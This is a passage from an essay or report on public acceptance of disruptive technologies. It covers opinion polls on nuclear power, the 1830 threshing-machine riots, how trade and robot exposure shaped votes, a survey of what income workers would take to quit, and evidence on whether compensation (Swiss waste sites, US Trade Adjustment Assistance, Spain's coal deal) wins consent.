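| Favour the use of nuclear energy | 55% (2023) | 61% (2025) |
| Want more emphasis on nuclear energy | 39% (2021) | 46% (2026) |
| Favour a nuclear plant in their area | 40% (2007) | 45% (2026) |

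Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) describes the 46% as a record. But 53% opposed a plant in their own area, and strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by almost two to one.

Swiss opinion has moved further toward nuclear power. *Security of supply takes centre stage* (Schäfer, 2026) reports a survey of 1,015 eligible voters from March and April. Of these, 79% wanted to keep existing plants running as long as they are safe, and 59% supported new next-generation plants, but only 48% supported new plants of current types. Most next-generation designs are still under development, so supporters can imagine them without the faults of today's plants. Support was 41% in 2013, well below the 59% now, but the questions were different then, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

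Some other polls suggest more enthusiasm than they can prove:

- Sustainability Online's *UK consumers favour nuclear over solar and wind, survey suggests* (2026) reports that 21% of people in Britain would give nuclear power priority, against 19% for solar and 18% for offshore wind. Nuclear came out ahead of each, but the two renewable sources together had far more support.
- World Nuclear News' *Cross-party interest in Australian nuclear future, poll suggests* (2026) reports that almost two thirds of Australians think the country should consider nuclear energy. A pro-nuclear group paid for the poll, and considering a reactor is a long way from agreeing to build one.
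- ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) found that 81% of Americans think it important to use nuclear energy together with wind and solar for affordable electricity. The question puts all three in one package, so part of the 81% may come from people who mainly like solar panels.

Despite these questions, the recovery in support is strong evidence against the claim that benefits never persuade. When Pew asked supporters for their main reason, most named a benefit. Forty percent said that nuclear power is clean or low in carbon, and others mentioned its efficiency, reliability or economic benefits. Only 13% said that it is safe. However, people may have formed their opinion in some other way and given these reasons afterward, and reactors emitted just as little carbon in 2020, when support was 16 points lower.

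Dread explains local opinion less well. Gallup has found that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, 48% of them strongly. That makes a data centre less welcome than a nuclear plant, even though it carries no risk of a meltdown. The wording may be part of the reason, because Gallup (2026) asked about a local nuclear plant "as one of the ways to provide electricity for the U.S.", which reminds people what the plant is for.

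### Why support recovered

The Swiss results suggest that concern about energy security underlies acceptance of nuclear power. In Schäfer's survey, 58% feared problems with the electricity supply in ten years' time, and 45% put a secure supply above both climate-neutral production and low prices. 55% agreed that solar and wind can't guarantee enough electricity and that nuclear plants are therefore necessary. This is the reasoning of a reluctant accepter who wants to avoid blackouts as well as climate change. It also fits prospect theory, which holds that people become more willing to take a risk when they expect to lose what they have.

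In the United States, the evidence that worry about energy raises support for nuclear power is mixed. Bisconti Research (2026), which specialises in opinion on nuclear energy, found that the more serious a problem people consider energy to be, the more they favour nuclear power. But over time, support has risen as worry has fallen. In 2022, Gallup found that 47% of Americans worried a great deal about the availability and affordability of energy, and opinion on nuclear power was evenly divided. By 2025, 35% worried a great deal and 61% supported nuclear energy. High prices may still have started the rise in support, since people can stay in favour of nuclear power after they stop worrying.

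Fading memories of accidents could also help explain the growing support for nuclear power, though the evidence is mixed. ecoAmerica reports that concerns about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018. If forgetting were the main cause, young people should be the most favourable, because they remember the fewest accidents. Gallup did find more support for a local plant among adults under 35 (50%) than among those aged 55 and over (39%). Among Republicans, however, Pew found less support for more plants among those under 30 (61%) than among those aged 65 and over (75%). Younger people were also less supportive in the Swiss survey after Fukushima. Forgetting is also usually gradual, while support for more plants in Pew's surveys rose 16 points in five years.

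Cues from party leaders may have helped raise support for nuclear power. Donald Trump's second administration and members of both parties in Congress support expansion, and this agreement gives neither side's voters a reason to object. Agreement between the parties is a more plausible influence than loyalty to Trump, which can't explain the whole increase. In Pew's surveys, support rose by 16 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats from 2020 to 2025, and Gallup had recorded part of the recovery by 2023, before Trump returned to office. Opinions on energy can follow party lines, as Republican support for solar and wind power fell steeply over the same period.

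Repeated polls can't separate these causes, because prices, party positions and memories all changed in the same years. By following the same people over time, researchers could see whether those whose bills rose most became more favourable. They could also randomly assign people to read about blackouts, prices or a party leader's endorsement, but that would show only what can change opinion, not what caused the changes in the polls. Bisconti Research has found that the belief that nuclear energy will be important for the country's electricity has stayed quite steady while support has gone up and down. This suggests that people didn't need to learn that nuclear power was useful before they changed their minds about it.

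A binding vote in Switzerland may give a firmer answer than any poll. Schäfer reports that 55% would vote for the "Blackout Initiative", which centre-right voters strongly associate with a secure electricity supply, while voters on the left are less clear about what it stands for. An alternative proposal that explicitly lifts the ban on new nuclear plants divides left and right more sharply. With either proposal, a campaign before the vote would make it hard for voters to overlook the reactors.

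## Job loss, social standing and votes

Workers who lose their jobs to machines or imports rarely get to vote directly on the change, as Swiss voters can on building reactors, so researchers look for their response in riots and ordinary elections. Burning a barn or switching parties takes more commitment than answering a survey. But it is harder to show that job losses caused the behaviour, because nobody assigns machines to towns at random.

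### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

English farm labourers once earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, by hand. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much grain. After 1810 the machines became cheaper and more reliable, and more farmers bought them. The Captain Swing riots broke out in Kent in August 1830 and soon spread. In more than 3,000 incidents, labourers and craftsmen set fires, looted, broke machines and attacked the authorities. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

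In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines had caused the riots. They located machines by searching 60 regional newspapers for adverts, such as those for farms sold with a thresher, and by reading farming surveys from the period. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of the others.

That gap could understate or overstate the machines' effect on rioting. Farmers may have avoided machines where they feared trouble, or something else may have led to both machines and riots in some parishes. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by their soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none. Economists call a factor like soil an instrument because it affects how many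 machines a parish has but should not affect rioting in any other way.

Parishes on light soil were no more prone to unrest than parishes on heavy soil before 1830, but they had roughly twice as many riots in 1830–32. This is good evidence that the machines contributed to the riots, although it would be weaker if the poor harvest of 1830 hit wheat-growing parishes harder than others.

By this method, each additional machine in the records led to about 6.5 more riots. That figure probably exaggerates the effect of a single machine, because the adverts missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of them had appeared in the adverts. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, each real machine led to about 0.7 more riots, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

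The link between machines and riots also seems to have depended on whether labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, it was only a third as strong as in the other half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive, because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups of parishes.

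The threshing machine benefited farming as a whole, but the profits went to landowners. It created no new skilled jobs, and horses, women and boys replaced the men who had threshed with flails. Labourers could truthfully be told that the country was getting richer, but the extra income was going to other people.

Whether the riots slowed the adoption of machines is less clear. The 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas, but the published article does not include this result. If correct, it would be an exception to Acemoglu and Robinson's rule that groups without political power rarely stop a technology.

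### Chinese imports and American elections

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, studied how American workers who lost jobs to imports voted as Chinese imports surged after 2001. They measured each local labour market's exposure by multiplying the growth in Chinese imports' market share in each industry by that industry's share of local jobs, then adding up the results. If furniture makers employ 10% of an area's workers and Chinese furniture's share of the American market grows by 20 percentage points, the area's exposure rises by 2 points. The average rise between 2002 and 2010 was 0.71 points.

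Imports can also grow because Americans are buying more of everything, which helps local factories too. To isolate the growth that came from China's side, Autor and colleagues used Chinese sales of the same goods to eight other rich countries as their instrument. If Chinese furniture is also gaining market share in Germany and Japan, the likely cause is that it has become better or cheaper, not that American demand has changed.

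They then compared an area more exposed than three quarters of the country with one more exposed than only a quarter. Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a conservative Republican to Congress rose by about 15 percentage points more in the more exposed area. A relative fall in the chance of electing a moderate Democrat accounted for more than half of that difference.

The effect on votes was much smaller than the effect on seats. In presidential elections, the Republican candidate gained about one percentage point in the same kind of comparison, an estimate only marginally distinguishable from chance. In congressional elections, the overall effect on the Republican vote was small and in some years negative, but the party gained votes in competitive districts, where a few votes can decide who wins. Autor and colleagues calculated in a related note that if Chinese imports had grown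 half as much, and nothing else about the election had changed, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Michigan and the presidency in 2016.

Some exposed places moved to the left rather than the right. Where non-Hispanic white people were a minority, liberal Democrats gained, again mostly from moderates of their own party. One explanation for the difference is that hard times make people identify more strongly with their ethnic or social group. Another is that groups compete for public money when there is less of it, and each supports the politicians it sees as its own.

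Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive". Che and colleagues found that exposure to Chinese trade seemed to hurt Republican presidential candidates, but they studied an earlier period and used a different method.

These votes are also hard to interpret as a refusal of trade, because the Republican Party officially supported free trade for most of the period. Clearer evidence comes from research by Feigenbaum and Hall, which Autor and colleagues cite. Members of Congress from both parties became more likely to support protectionist bills when their districts faced more import competition. Voters apparently got some of the protection they wanted whichever party they chose.

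### Robots and European elections

No large party in western Europe has campaigned mainly against industrial robots, so opposition to them is even harder to see in election results. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) looked for this opposition in individuals' votes in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. People more exposed to robots were more likely to vote for radical-right parties.

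A person's current job can be a misleading measure of their exposure to robots. A former welder who now drives a taxi would look safe, although robots may be why he is driving a taxi. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of the research, instead based exposure on people's own characteristics and the jobs common in their region before the study began, combined with how fast their country adopted robots.

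A country might also install robots for reasons connected with its politics, for example because its government subsidises factories. To account for this, the 2019 study used the pace of robot adoption in other countries as an instrument, much as the research on Chinese imports did.

The 2019 study suggests some ways exposure leads to such votes. People who were more exposed thought their economic situation was worse and were less satisfied with their government and with democracy. They also felt less able to influence politics, so their complaints were about who makes decisions as well as about money.

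Losing a job to a robot does not obviously lead to voting for the radical right rather than, say, a party that promises higher unemployment benefits. Stanig told PsyPost that the political shift has many causes, and that he suspects the decline of trade unions helps explain why voters moved to the right. In a study of 15 countries, Anelli and co-authors found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots, mainly because jobs moved from unionised industries to less unionised ones. Workers who lost their jobs there may also have lost the union that used to tell them whom to blame.

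### The people who gained

Automation also benefits some voters. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022) studied British workers between 1997 and 2017. Magistro and colleagues report that the study found digital technology helped moderately and highly educated workers and slightly harmed less educated ones. Those who benefited became more likely to vote and to support the party in government.

This is rare evidence from outside a survey that benefits can increase political support. The workers did not have to believe a promise, because they had already received the gains. The result fits the theory that people object when they doubt the gains will reach them, and Fernandez and Rodrik's prediction that support for a reform grows once the winners know who they are. But a vote for the government does not necessarily show approval of the technology, since workers who are doing well may reward whichever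 party is in power.

Schöll and Kurer found something similar in Germany, where new service and office jobs made up for the loss of factory and routine work in regions that invested heavily in robots or computers. People in the new jobs tend to support mainstream parties, and Schöll and Kurer think this outweighs the political effect of the lost jobs. However, the people in the new jobs may not be the ones who lost the old ones. A region's politics can become calmer because different people work there, even if those who lost out are as angry as ever.

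AI might produce fewer winners than digital technology did, or different ones. In Britain, digital technology rewarded educated workers, but Amodei expects AI to disrupt entry-level office jobs, which many educated workers hold.

### Blaming foreigners for machines

Workers who lose out also have to decide what to blame. In *Misattributed blame?*, Wu (2021) used a national survey from the 2016 American election to compare workers by how easily their jobs could be automated. Those at higher risk were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want limits on immigration, even after Wu accounted for the usual explanations of such views.

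Wu argues that people blame foreigners for jobs lost to automation. Politicians encourage this because foreigners fit a story of "us versus them", and a tariff or a border wall sounds like a simple remedy. Campaigning against efficient machines is harder because few people would give up cash machines to bring back bank tellers. In a 2011 survey, only 7% of Americans thought more emphasis on technology would be a bad thing. Hillary Clinton was the only major candidate in 2016 to acknowledge the problem of automation, and her campaign website mentioned it six times.

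Chinese imports may deserve some of the blame, though. Wu cites an estimate that higher productivity caused over 85% of the manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2010, and trade only 13%. But Autor and colleagues point to a large body of research finding that Chinese imports caused heavy and lasting job losses. Robots and imports can also threaten the same factory job, so a worker who blames China may have noticed one real threat and missed the other.

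If Wu is right, a lack of protest against a technology is poor evidence that people accept its effects, because they may be protesting against something else. Opposition could also increase suddenly if they started to blame the technology instead. That may already be happening with AI, since far more Americans now call it harmful than objected to technology in 2011. AI is also easier to blame than industrial robots were, because it comes from a few well-known companies whose leaders have publicly predicted job losses.

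### Keeping the job but losing rank

Some political scientists think the fear of losing social standing helps explain these votes. Lost income alone doesn't explain them well, because people who have lost money should want more government support, yet many turned to parties that promise little of it.

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, describes this theory as it appears in two works, *The Politics of Social Status* by Noam Gidron and Peter Hall (2017) and *The Declining Middle* by Thomas Kurer (2020). Income and social standing usually go together, but people can lose standing without losing income. For example, a bookkeeper might keep her job and salary while software takes over the difficult parts of her work. New graduates in other departments overtake her, and her son's teachers no longer recommend bookkeeping as a career. She has moved down relative to everyone else, and politicians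 who promise to restore the old order may appeal to her.

The theory fits what often happens to routine work. Magistro and colleagues cite research by Kurer and Aina Gallego, which found that routine occupations shrank mainly because firms hired fewer people to replace those who retired, while many existing workers kept their jobs until early retirement. Counting layoffs would therefore miss most of the people who worked in these occupations as they declined.

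The idea that people care about social standing also fits evidence on who votes for the radical right. A summary by the Institute for the Future of Work reports that these parties attract routine workers who are "just about managing" and fear moving down, while people already in real hardship become more apathetic. But fear of moving down could also be fear of losing money later, so this pattern doesn't show that people care about standing rather than money.

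Anelli and colleagues' results also suggest that loss of standing does not fully explain the link between robots and votes. Exposure to robots still predicted radical-right voting after the researchers accounted for people's sense that their status was under threat. If robots affected votes only by making people feel they were losing status, that link should have mostly disappeared. But survey questions measure such feelings imperfectly, so status could matter more than the result suggests.

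Losing a job to a machine may also hurt a person's pride less than losing it to another person. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, found that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by robots. But when they imagined losing their own job, they preferred to be replaced by a robot. They saw this as less of a threat to their self-worth, but more of a threat to their economic future.

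Automation may not be especially damaging to self-respect, at least at the moment of replacement. A worker replaced by another person may conclude that he is better than she is, but few people feel humiliated because a calculator is faster at sums. Self-respect is not quite the same as social standing, however. If a machine makes a whole skill worthless, other people may stop admiring that skill, even if they think no less of the person who had it. Automation also threatens a worker's economic future more than replacement by another person does, which could make her want more help.

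### What workers would accept to quit

Jacobs, who works at Oxford University and Google DeepMind, tried to measure what people would lose along with their jobs. In June and July 2026, the polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India for him, with support from Google DeepMind. Respondents rated how important different aspects of work were to them, and Jacobs sorted the workers into four groups:

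- intrinsic, who most value purpose, learning or contributing to society
- transactional, who most value pay and benefits
- community, who most value belonging and meeting people
- status-driven, who most value status or recognition from others

He then asked what guaranteed income would persuade them to leave their job. The offers started at 60% of their current salary and rose in steps of 10 points to 120%, with benefits such as health care and pensions unchanged. About three quarters would leave for their full salary or less, but 20% refused even 120%.

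| Group | Share of classified workers | Median income needed to quit, as a share of salary | Would refuse 120% | Would seek other paid work or start a business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intrinsic | 33% | 90% | 23% | 46% |
| Transactional | 26% | 80% | 14% | 39% |
| Community | 23% | 80% | 17% | 46% |
| Status-driven | 17% | 70% | 17% | 55% |

The last column comes from a separate question about what people would do if they lost their job and received a basic income. The groups were spread fairly evenly across income levels and between office and manual work, so caring about more than pay is not limited to the well paid. The differences between countries were larger, with transactional workers making up 38% of the American workers in the table and 19% of the Danish ones.

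Jacobs's sorting method makes the non-financial groups look somewhat larger than they might otherwise. About a third of the classified workers gave their highest score to two or three kinds of reward. He put each of them in whichever of the tied groups was rarest at that score, often a non-financial one. A worker who rated pay and purpose equally highly could therefore count as intrinsic.

### Whether the refusals show that money falls short

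The 20% who refused to stop working for 120% of their pay are the best evidence that money can't replace everything a job provides. If they cared only about income, they would have accepted. Some may have refused because they expected promotions that would soon raise their pay above that. But workers under 30, who have the most promotions ahead of them, asked for less on average than older workers. Jacobs concludes that expected raises can't fully explain the refusals.

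The figure is also somewhat lower outside India. In the other three countries, 16% to 18% refused, compared with 29% in India, where the online sample contained too many educated office workers. Because the offers stopped at 120%, some of the workers who refused might have accepted 150%, but nobody knows how many.

The other 80% are a problem for the claim. Jacobs's own model sets out what a worker should demand:

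income needed to quit = current pay + (value of the job apart from pay − value of life without it)

Both bracketed values are amounts of money. If a job's purpose, companionship and social standing are worth more to a person than what she could enjoy without it, she should demand more than her current pay to leave. Yet just over half of respondents would leave for 80% of their pay or less. Someone who earns $60,000 and would quit for $48,000 would give up $12,000 a year to have her time back, even though she may value her colleagues highly. For most respondents, then, the job's non-financial rewards were real but smaller than the burden of doing it.

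The differences between the groups are also modest. Among people who accepted one of the offers, intrinsic workers asked for about 2 percentage points more than transactional ones, after Jacobs adjusted for age, income, occupation and country. Including those who refused every offer raises the difference to nearly 6 points. On a salary of $60,000, the difference is about $1,100 to $3,500 a year, which a slightly more generous payment could cover.

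The status-driven group fits the theory least well. If money can't replace social standing, these workers should have demanded the most, but they asked for the least. Jacobs suggests that they would use the income to support themselves while they looked for a more prestigious job or started a business. More of them than of the other workers planned to keep working, but that difference almost vanished after he adjusted for age, income and similar factors. They were also more confident of finding an equally good job elsewhere.

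The status-driven workers were leaving one job with an income and a good chance of finding another, so they may not have been giving up their status. An AI system that could do most jobs would take away that chance of finding another. To test the theory properly, a survey would have to ask what income people would accept if they could never do paid work again. Jacobs also identified status-driven workers with a single question about status and recognition, which may have picked out ambitious people more than people afraid of falling behind.

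The survey offers little support for the link between standing and votes either. Workers who thought AI would probably replace them were not clearly more likely to favour right-wing or populist parties, whichever group they belonged to. Workers who expected AI to damage jobs across their industry were more pessimistic about its effect on politics, and somewhat more so if they valued their work for reasons other than pay. But general pessimism could explain their answers to both questions.

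The answers on pay have a similar problem. Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them would quit for less. They may have reasoned that a guaranteed 70% is better than a job that could vanish next year. If so, fear lowers the payment people will accept, and a company that found workers increasingly willing to take a payoff might be mistaking resignation for consent. Or the worried workers may have accepted less because their jobs were worse. Bad jobs could also explain why some people care mainly about pay, since dull work offers little else to value.

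Everyone in the survey could also say no. Friends may envy a worker who chooses to quit with a guaranteed income, but a worker whose employer replaces her with software has made no such choice, even if she receives the same sum. Baron and Jurney's participants often rejected beneficial reforms because the reforms would take away people's choices, and a dismissed worker could object to her payment for the same reason. Researchers could measure how much this matters by asking some workers what payment they would accept to leave and others what payment would make up for being dismissed.

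## Whether compensation wins consent

If a technology makes a country richer overall, the winners can afford to pay the losers, and Jacobs's survey suggests many workers would take the money. But a payment can win consent only if people find it acceptable and believe they will receive it. Swiss villagers, American factory workers and Spanish miners reacted very differently to offers of compensation.

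### A payment that halved support

In 1993 the Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen was a possible site for an underground radioactive waste repository. In a survey, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept it if the Swiss parliament decided to build it there. The interviewers then asked the same people again, adding that every resident would receive a yearly payment.

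Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the resulting 1997 paper, reports that 50.8% of 305 residents accepted the repository without a payment and 24.6% accepted it with one. Acceptance fell from about 155 people to about 75, so at least 80 residents withdrew their consent when payment was offered. In a second survey of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

The size of the payment made no difference. Interviewers offered some residents about $2,200 a year per person and others as much as $6,500. They then raised the offer to up to $8,700 for those who refused, and only one person changed their mind.

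Ordinary price theory predicts the opposite, that a payment should persuade some of the people who had refused and deter nobody who had agreed. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explained the result by crowding out, in which an offer of payment for an act weakens the civic or moral motive for doing it. Suppose a resident thinks living near the repository is as bad as losing $5,000 a year, but she accepts it without payment because her sense of duty to her country outweighs a loss of up to $6,000 a year. An offer of $3,000 a year should make her more willing. But if the offer removes her sense of duty, she has only $3,000 to set against the $5,000 loss, and she refuses.

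On this account, she would consent again if she were paid more than $5,000. But almost nobody who had refused changed their mind when the offer was raised, so either most of them would have needed far more than $8,700 a year to accept the burden, or they weren't comparing it with money at all.

### Danger money and bribes

A payment may also make a site look more dangerous, because residents may wonder why they are being paid to accept it. If they reasoned like this, larger offers should have alarmed them more, but they didn't. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee also asked whether people saw a link between the size of the payment and the level of risk, and very few did. These findings weaken the explanation but don't rule it out, because any payment could worry people, whatever the amount, and they may not know what influenced them.

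Others may have taken the payment for a bribe. *The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard* (1996), by Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Reiner Eichenberger, reports that more than four in five of those who refused the money said they could not be bribed. This explanation is close to crowding out, but it has different implications for designing an offer. A large enough sum should still persuade someone who has only lost her sense of duty, whereas someone who feels insulted may refuse a larger sum even more firmly, yet accept the same money as a new school for the village. Later research by Carol Mansfield and co-authors (2002) supports the bribe explanation, since people tend to see benefits for a whole community as more appropriate, and less like bribes, than cash.

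Some residents may also have changed their answer because they were asked twice. Everyone was first asked the question with no money offered, and the interviewers never repeated that version, so nobody knows how many would have changed their answer anyway. Asking the two questions of separate groups would have ruled this out, though repetition alone is unlikely to halve support.

Half of the residents said in a survey that they would take their country's nuclear waste without compensation. Loss aversion and doubt about personal gain can't easily explain this, which suggests that people will sometimes consent to a burden because they think somebody has to bear it. However, when the voters of the surrounding canton, Nidwalden, decided on the project itself, they rejected it in 1995 and again in 2002.

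### The region chosen in 2022

Switzerland now has another proposed site, at Nördlich Lägern in the north of the country. In an autumn 2023 survey reported in Nagra's *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?*, 68% of 800 people in Nördlich Lägern said they would accept a repository in their own region, as did 66% of 1,006 people across the country.

Nagra commissioned the survey from the research institute gfs.bern. Nagra is responsible for disposing of the waste and proposed the site in September 2022, so it has an interest in a favourable result. One in four people in the region didn't know about the plans, so some of the 68% may have given an opinion on something they had just heard of. Those opinions could change once building starts.

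gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* (2024) reports that 71% of people nationally and 64% in the region agreed that the host region should receive a reward, as long as it was not excessive. Money seems less offensive here than in the 1993 result, but the two findings don't contradict each other, because gfs.bern did not measure acceptance with and without a payment. Its question also concerned a reward for the region that has the repository, which is easier to see as thanks than as the price of a resident's vote.

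Few of those who accept the repository seem to accept it for the money. Only 39% of respondents thought it would benefit a region economically, so more than a quarter of them must have been willing to accept one without expecting it to. In Nördlich Lägern, 84% expected extra income for the municipality, but 53% also expected property values to fall. Nationwide, 84% agreed that it was only fair to store Swiss waste in Switzerland.

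Confidence in how the authorities chose the site may help explain the acceptance. Almost three quarters of respondents believed that geology, and therefore safety, had been fundamental to the choice. A resident who thinks the site was chosen for its geology has less reason to suspect that politicians picked her village because it was weak or could be bought. Pius Krütli and co-authors, who had earlier studied the failed project in Nidwalden, found in *The Process Matters* (2012) that a fair procedure mattered a great deal to how people judged the choice of a site, and not only who ended up with the waste. Nagra's survey can't show that procedure caused the acceptance, but 52% of respondents felt that Nagra was dealing with their concerns satisfactorily, while 17% felt that it wasn't taking them seriously.

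### American workers who lost jobs to imports

The United States has tried compensation on a much larger scale. In 1962, President Kennedy's government combined freer trade with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. The programme's political purpose was to reduce opposition to trade agreements.

Before workers could apply for benefits, a group of them, or a union, firm or state agency on their behalf, had to petition the Labor Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023). Officials then investigated whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. If they certified the group, each member still had to apply through a state agency.

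The main benefits were retraining and a weekly payment at the same rate as unemployment benefit. Together with unemployment insurance, the payments could last 130 weeks. People aged 50 and over who took a worse-paid job could instead claim half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 in total, for up to two years. A machinist whose pay fell from $50,000 to $36,000 would lose $28,000 over those two years, get back $10,000, and receive nothing after that.

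The U.S. Department of Labor's *National Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2010) found that only half of eligible workers took part in the program. Among participants aged 50 and over, 4% used the payments offered to workers whose new jobs paid less. Use was low mainly because participants had trouble finding a job and the ordinary income support was more attractive.

The money was also small compared with other government spending caused by import competition. Autor, Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) estimated that when an area's exposure to Chinese imports rose by $1,000 per worker, Trade Adjustment Assistance rose by $0.23 per resident and disability benefits by $8. In *Who Gets Compensated Following Trade Liberalization?*, Kim and Pelc thought the first figure was too low because it assumed that the assistance went to the same places as unemployment benefits. Using the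 addresses on 36,646 petitions, they raised it to $0.40. Disability benefits still rose 20 times as much, and people who start receiving them seldom return to work.

Kim and Pelc blame the petition process, which requires workers to know that the programme exists and organise themselves to use it. A trade union official told them about people in retraining who did not know they might have qualified for $20,000 in income support. Areas facing the same import competition filed fewer petitions when their representative in Congress had voted against the programme, so a laid-off worker's chance of compensation depended partly on the representative's position.

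Unions supported the programme in principle but sometimes called it "burial insurance". They thought it made trade deals easier to pass and moved workers into industries with weaker unions. Kapstein's *Trade Liberalization and the Politics of Trade Adjustment Assistance* similarly describes how workers' early enthusiasm turned into scepticism as the programme failed to cover their losses.

### Votes and demands for protection

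Even this patchy compensation seems to have softened the political reaction to trade. Yotam Margalit (2011) compared American presidents' local vote shares with layoffs at individual plants. Voters punished the president's party more for jobs lost to foreign competition, particularly when a firm moved work abroad, than for other job losses. But between 2000 and 2004 they punished it less in areas where the government had certified more of the affected workers for assistance.

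Workers and firms also seem to ask for fewer tariffs when they have received trade adjustment assistance. In *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, Kim and Pelc (2021) found fewer calls for protection in counties with a history of successful petitions for this assistance than in counties that faced similar import competition but had no such history. The pattern held within the steel industry, which often asks for protection. Democratic candidates also gained votes where petitions had succeeded.

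Both studies compare places, and successful petitions were not spread among them at random. Kim and Pelc's earlier work shows that a petition's success depended on local politicians, who may also have affected votes and demands for tariffs in other ways. The comparison within one industry removes some of these differences but not all. Still, the two studies point in the same direction, and because they measure what people did after receiving help, they are better evidence on compensation than the Latin American survey, in which a vague mention of compensation failed to soften bad news about jobs.

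Fewer demands for tariffs may also mean workers had given up on saving the industry. In 1976, for example, American shoe manufacturers asked for protection from imports. President Gerald Ford refused and instead offered their workers faster access to Trade Adjustment Assistance. Workers who then enrolled in retraining were not agreeing to the imports.

### The programme's expiry

Congress usually renewed the assistance when it wanted to expand trade. The last renewal, in 2015, passed together with a bill that made it easier for the president to negotiate trade agreements. Under the renewal's terms, service workers lost their eligibility in July 2021, and the Labor Department had to stop certifying anyone new in July 2022.

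Workers kept applying, but the department could not investigate their petitions. United Steelworkers' *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination*, a fact sheet updated in December 2024, reports 995 such petitions covering 150,058 workers. In late 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025) still described the programme as being phased out. House members introduced the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in March 2026 to revive it, and the bill went to a committee.

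This is a clear example of the commitment problem in the economic models. A worker who accepted freer trade in 2015 because she was counting on assistance would have been right to do so for a few years. If imports closed her factory in 2023, she would have received no assistance. No one had to break a promise, because the law authorized help only until a set date.

The expiry of Trade Adjustment Assistance also ended a programme that worked for some of the people it reached. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program FY 2023 Annual Report* found that about 77% of participants had a new job within six months of leaving the programme, and that their earnings averaged 106.5% of their old pay. The earnings figure overstates the programme's benefit, because participants had spent an average of 1.7 years in it while prices and wages generally rose. The report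 also doesn't compare participants with similar workers who got no help.

### Spanish miners who agreed to closures

Spain's coal agreement is the clearest case of compensation coinciding with political support. In June 2018 a new Socialist government took office intending to act on climate change. Its minister for the ecological transition, Teresa Ribera, negotiated with mining companies, unions and regional governments for six weeks. In October they agreed to close 28 mines by the end of 2019. industriAll Europe's *Just Transition Agreement* (2025) lists three unions and the coal employers' association among the parties.

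The government promised €250 million for the mining areas between 2019 and 2027. The deal covered 1,677 miners and subcontractors:

- Miners over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early.
- Younger miners received €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for each year of service, and access to retraining.
- Mining municipalities received money for new businesses, economic development and environmental restoration.

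The agreement became law in January 2019, and Spain held a general election that April. Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino compared 108 municipalities in or near the affected coalfields with 416 others in the same three provinces. The Socialists had done better in the mining areas by about the same margin from 2008 to 2016. In 2019 the margin grew by 1.8 percentage points. The researchers attribute the growth to the agreement, because it applied only to the mining areas and there had been no similar growth in earlier elections.

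An increase of 1.8 points is small, but a government that closes the main local industry would normally expect to lose votes, as American presidents did in Margalit's study. Some of the gain could still come from other changes in those areas, such as more intensive campaigning.

Payments to individual miners don't seem to explain the Socialists' gain, which was no larger in mining municipalities where miners made up more of the population. The gain was larger in Asturias, where 31% of workers in the mining sector belonged to a union, than in León and Teruel, where about 20% did. Unions in Asturias held meetings to explain the agreement and publicly backed the Socialists before the election. The comparison covers only three provinces, and Asturias may have differed for other reasons, but the interviews support the same explanation. Negotiators on both sides said they would have preferred a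 later closing date but respected the minister's honesty about it.

### Why some promises are easier to believe

The Swiss offer, the American programme and the Spanish agreement differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Wolfenschiessen survey | Trade Adjustment Assistance | Spanish coal agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Together with the request | After the job loss | Before the closures |
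| Legal force | None, since the offer was hypothetical | A law with an end date | A law passed within three months |
| Form | Yearly cash for each resident | Retraining and temporary income | Pensions, severance pay and local investment |
| Who set the terms | Researchers | Congress | Government, unions and employers |
| Result | Acceptance fell by half | Milder backlash where workers received help | Governing party gained votes |

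Everything changes at once between these cases, so they can't show which difference was decisive. Other research helps with some of them.

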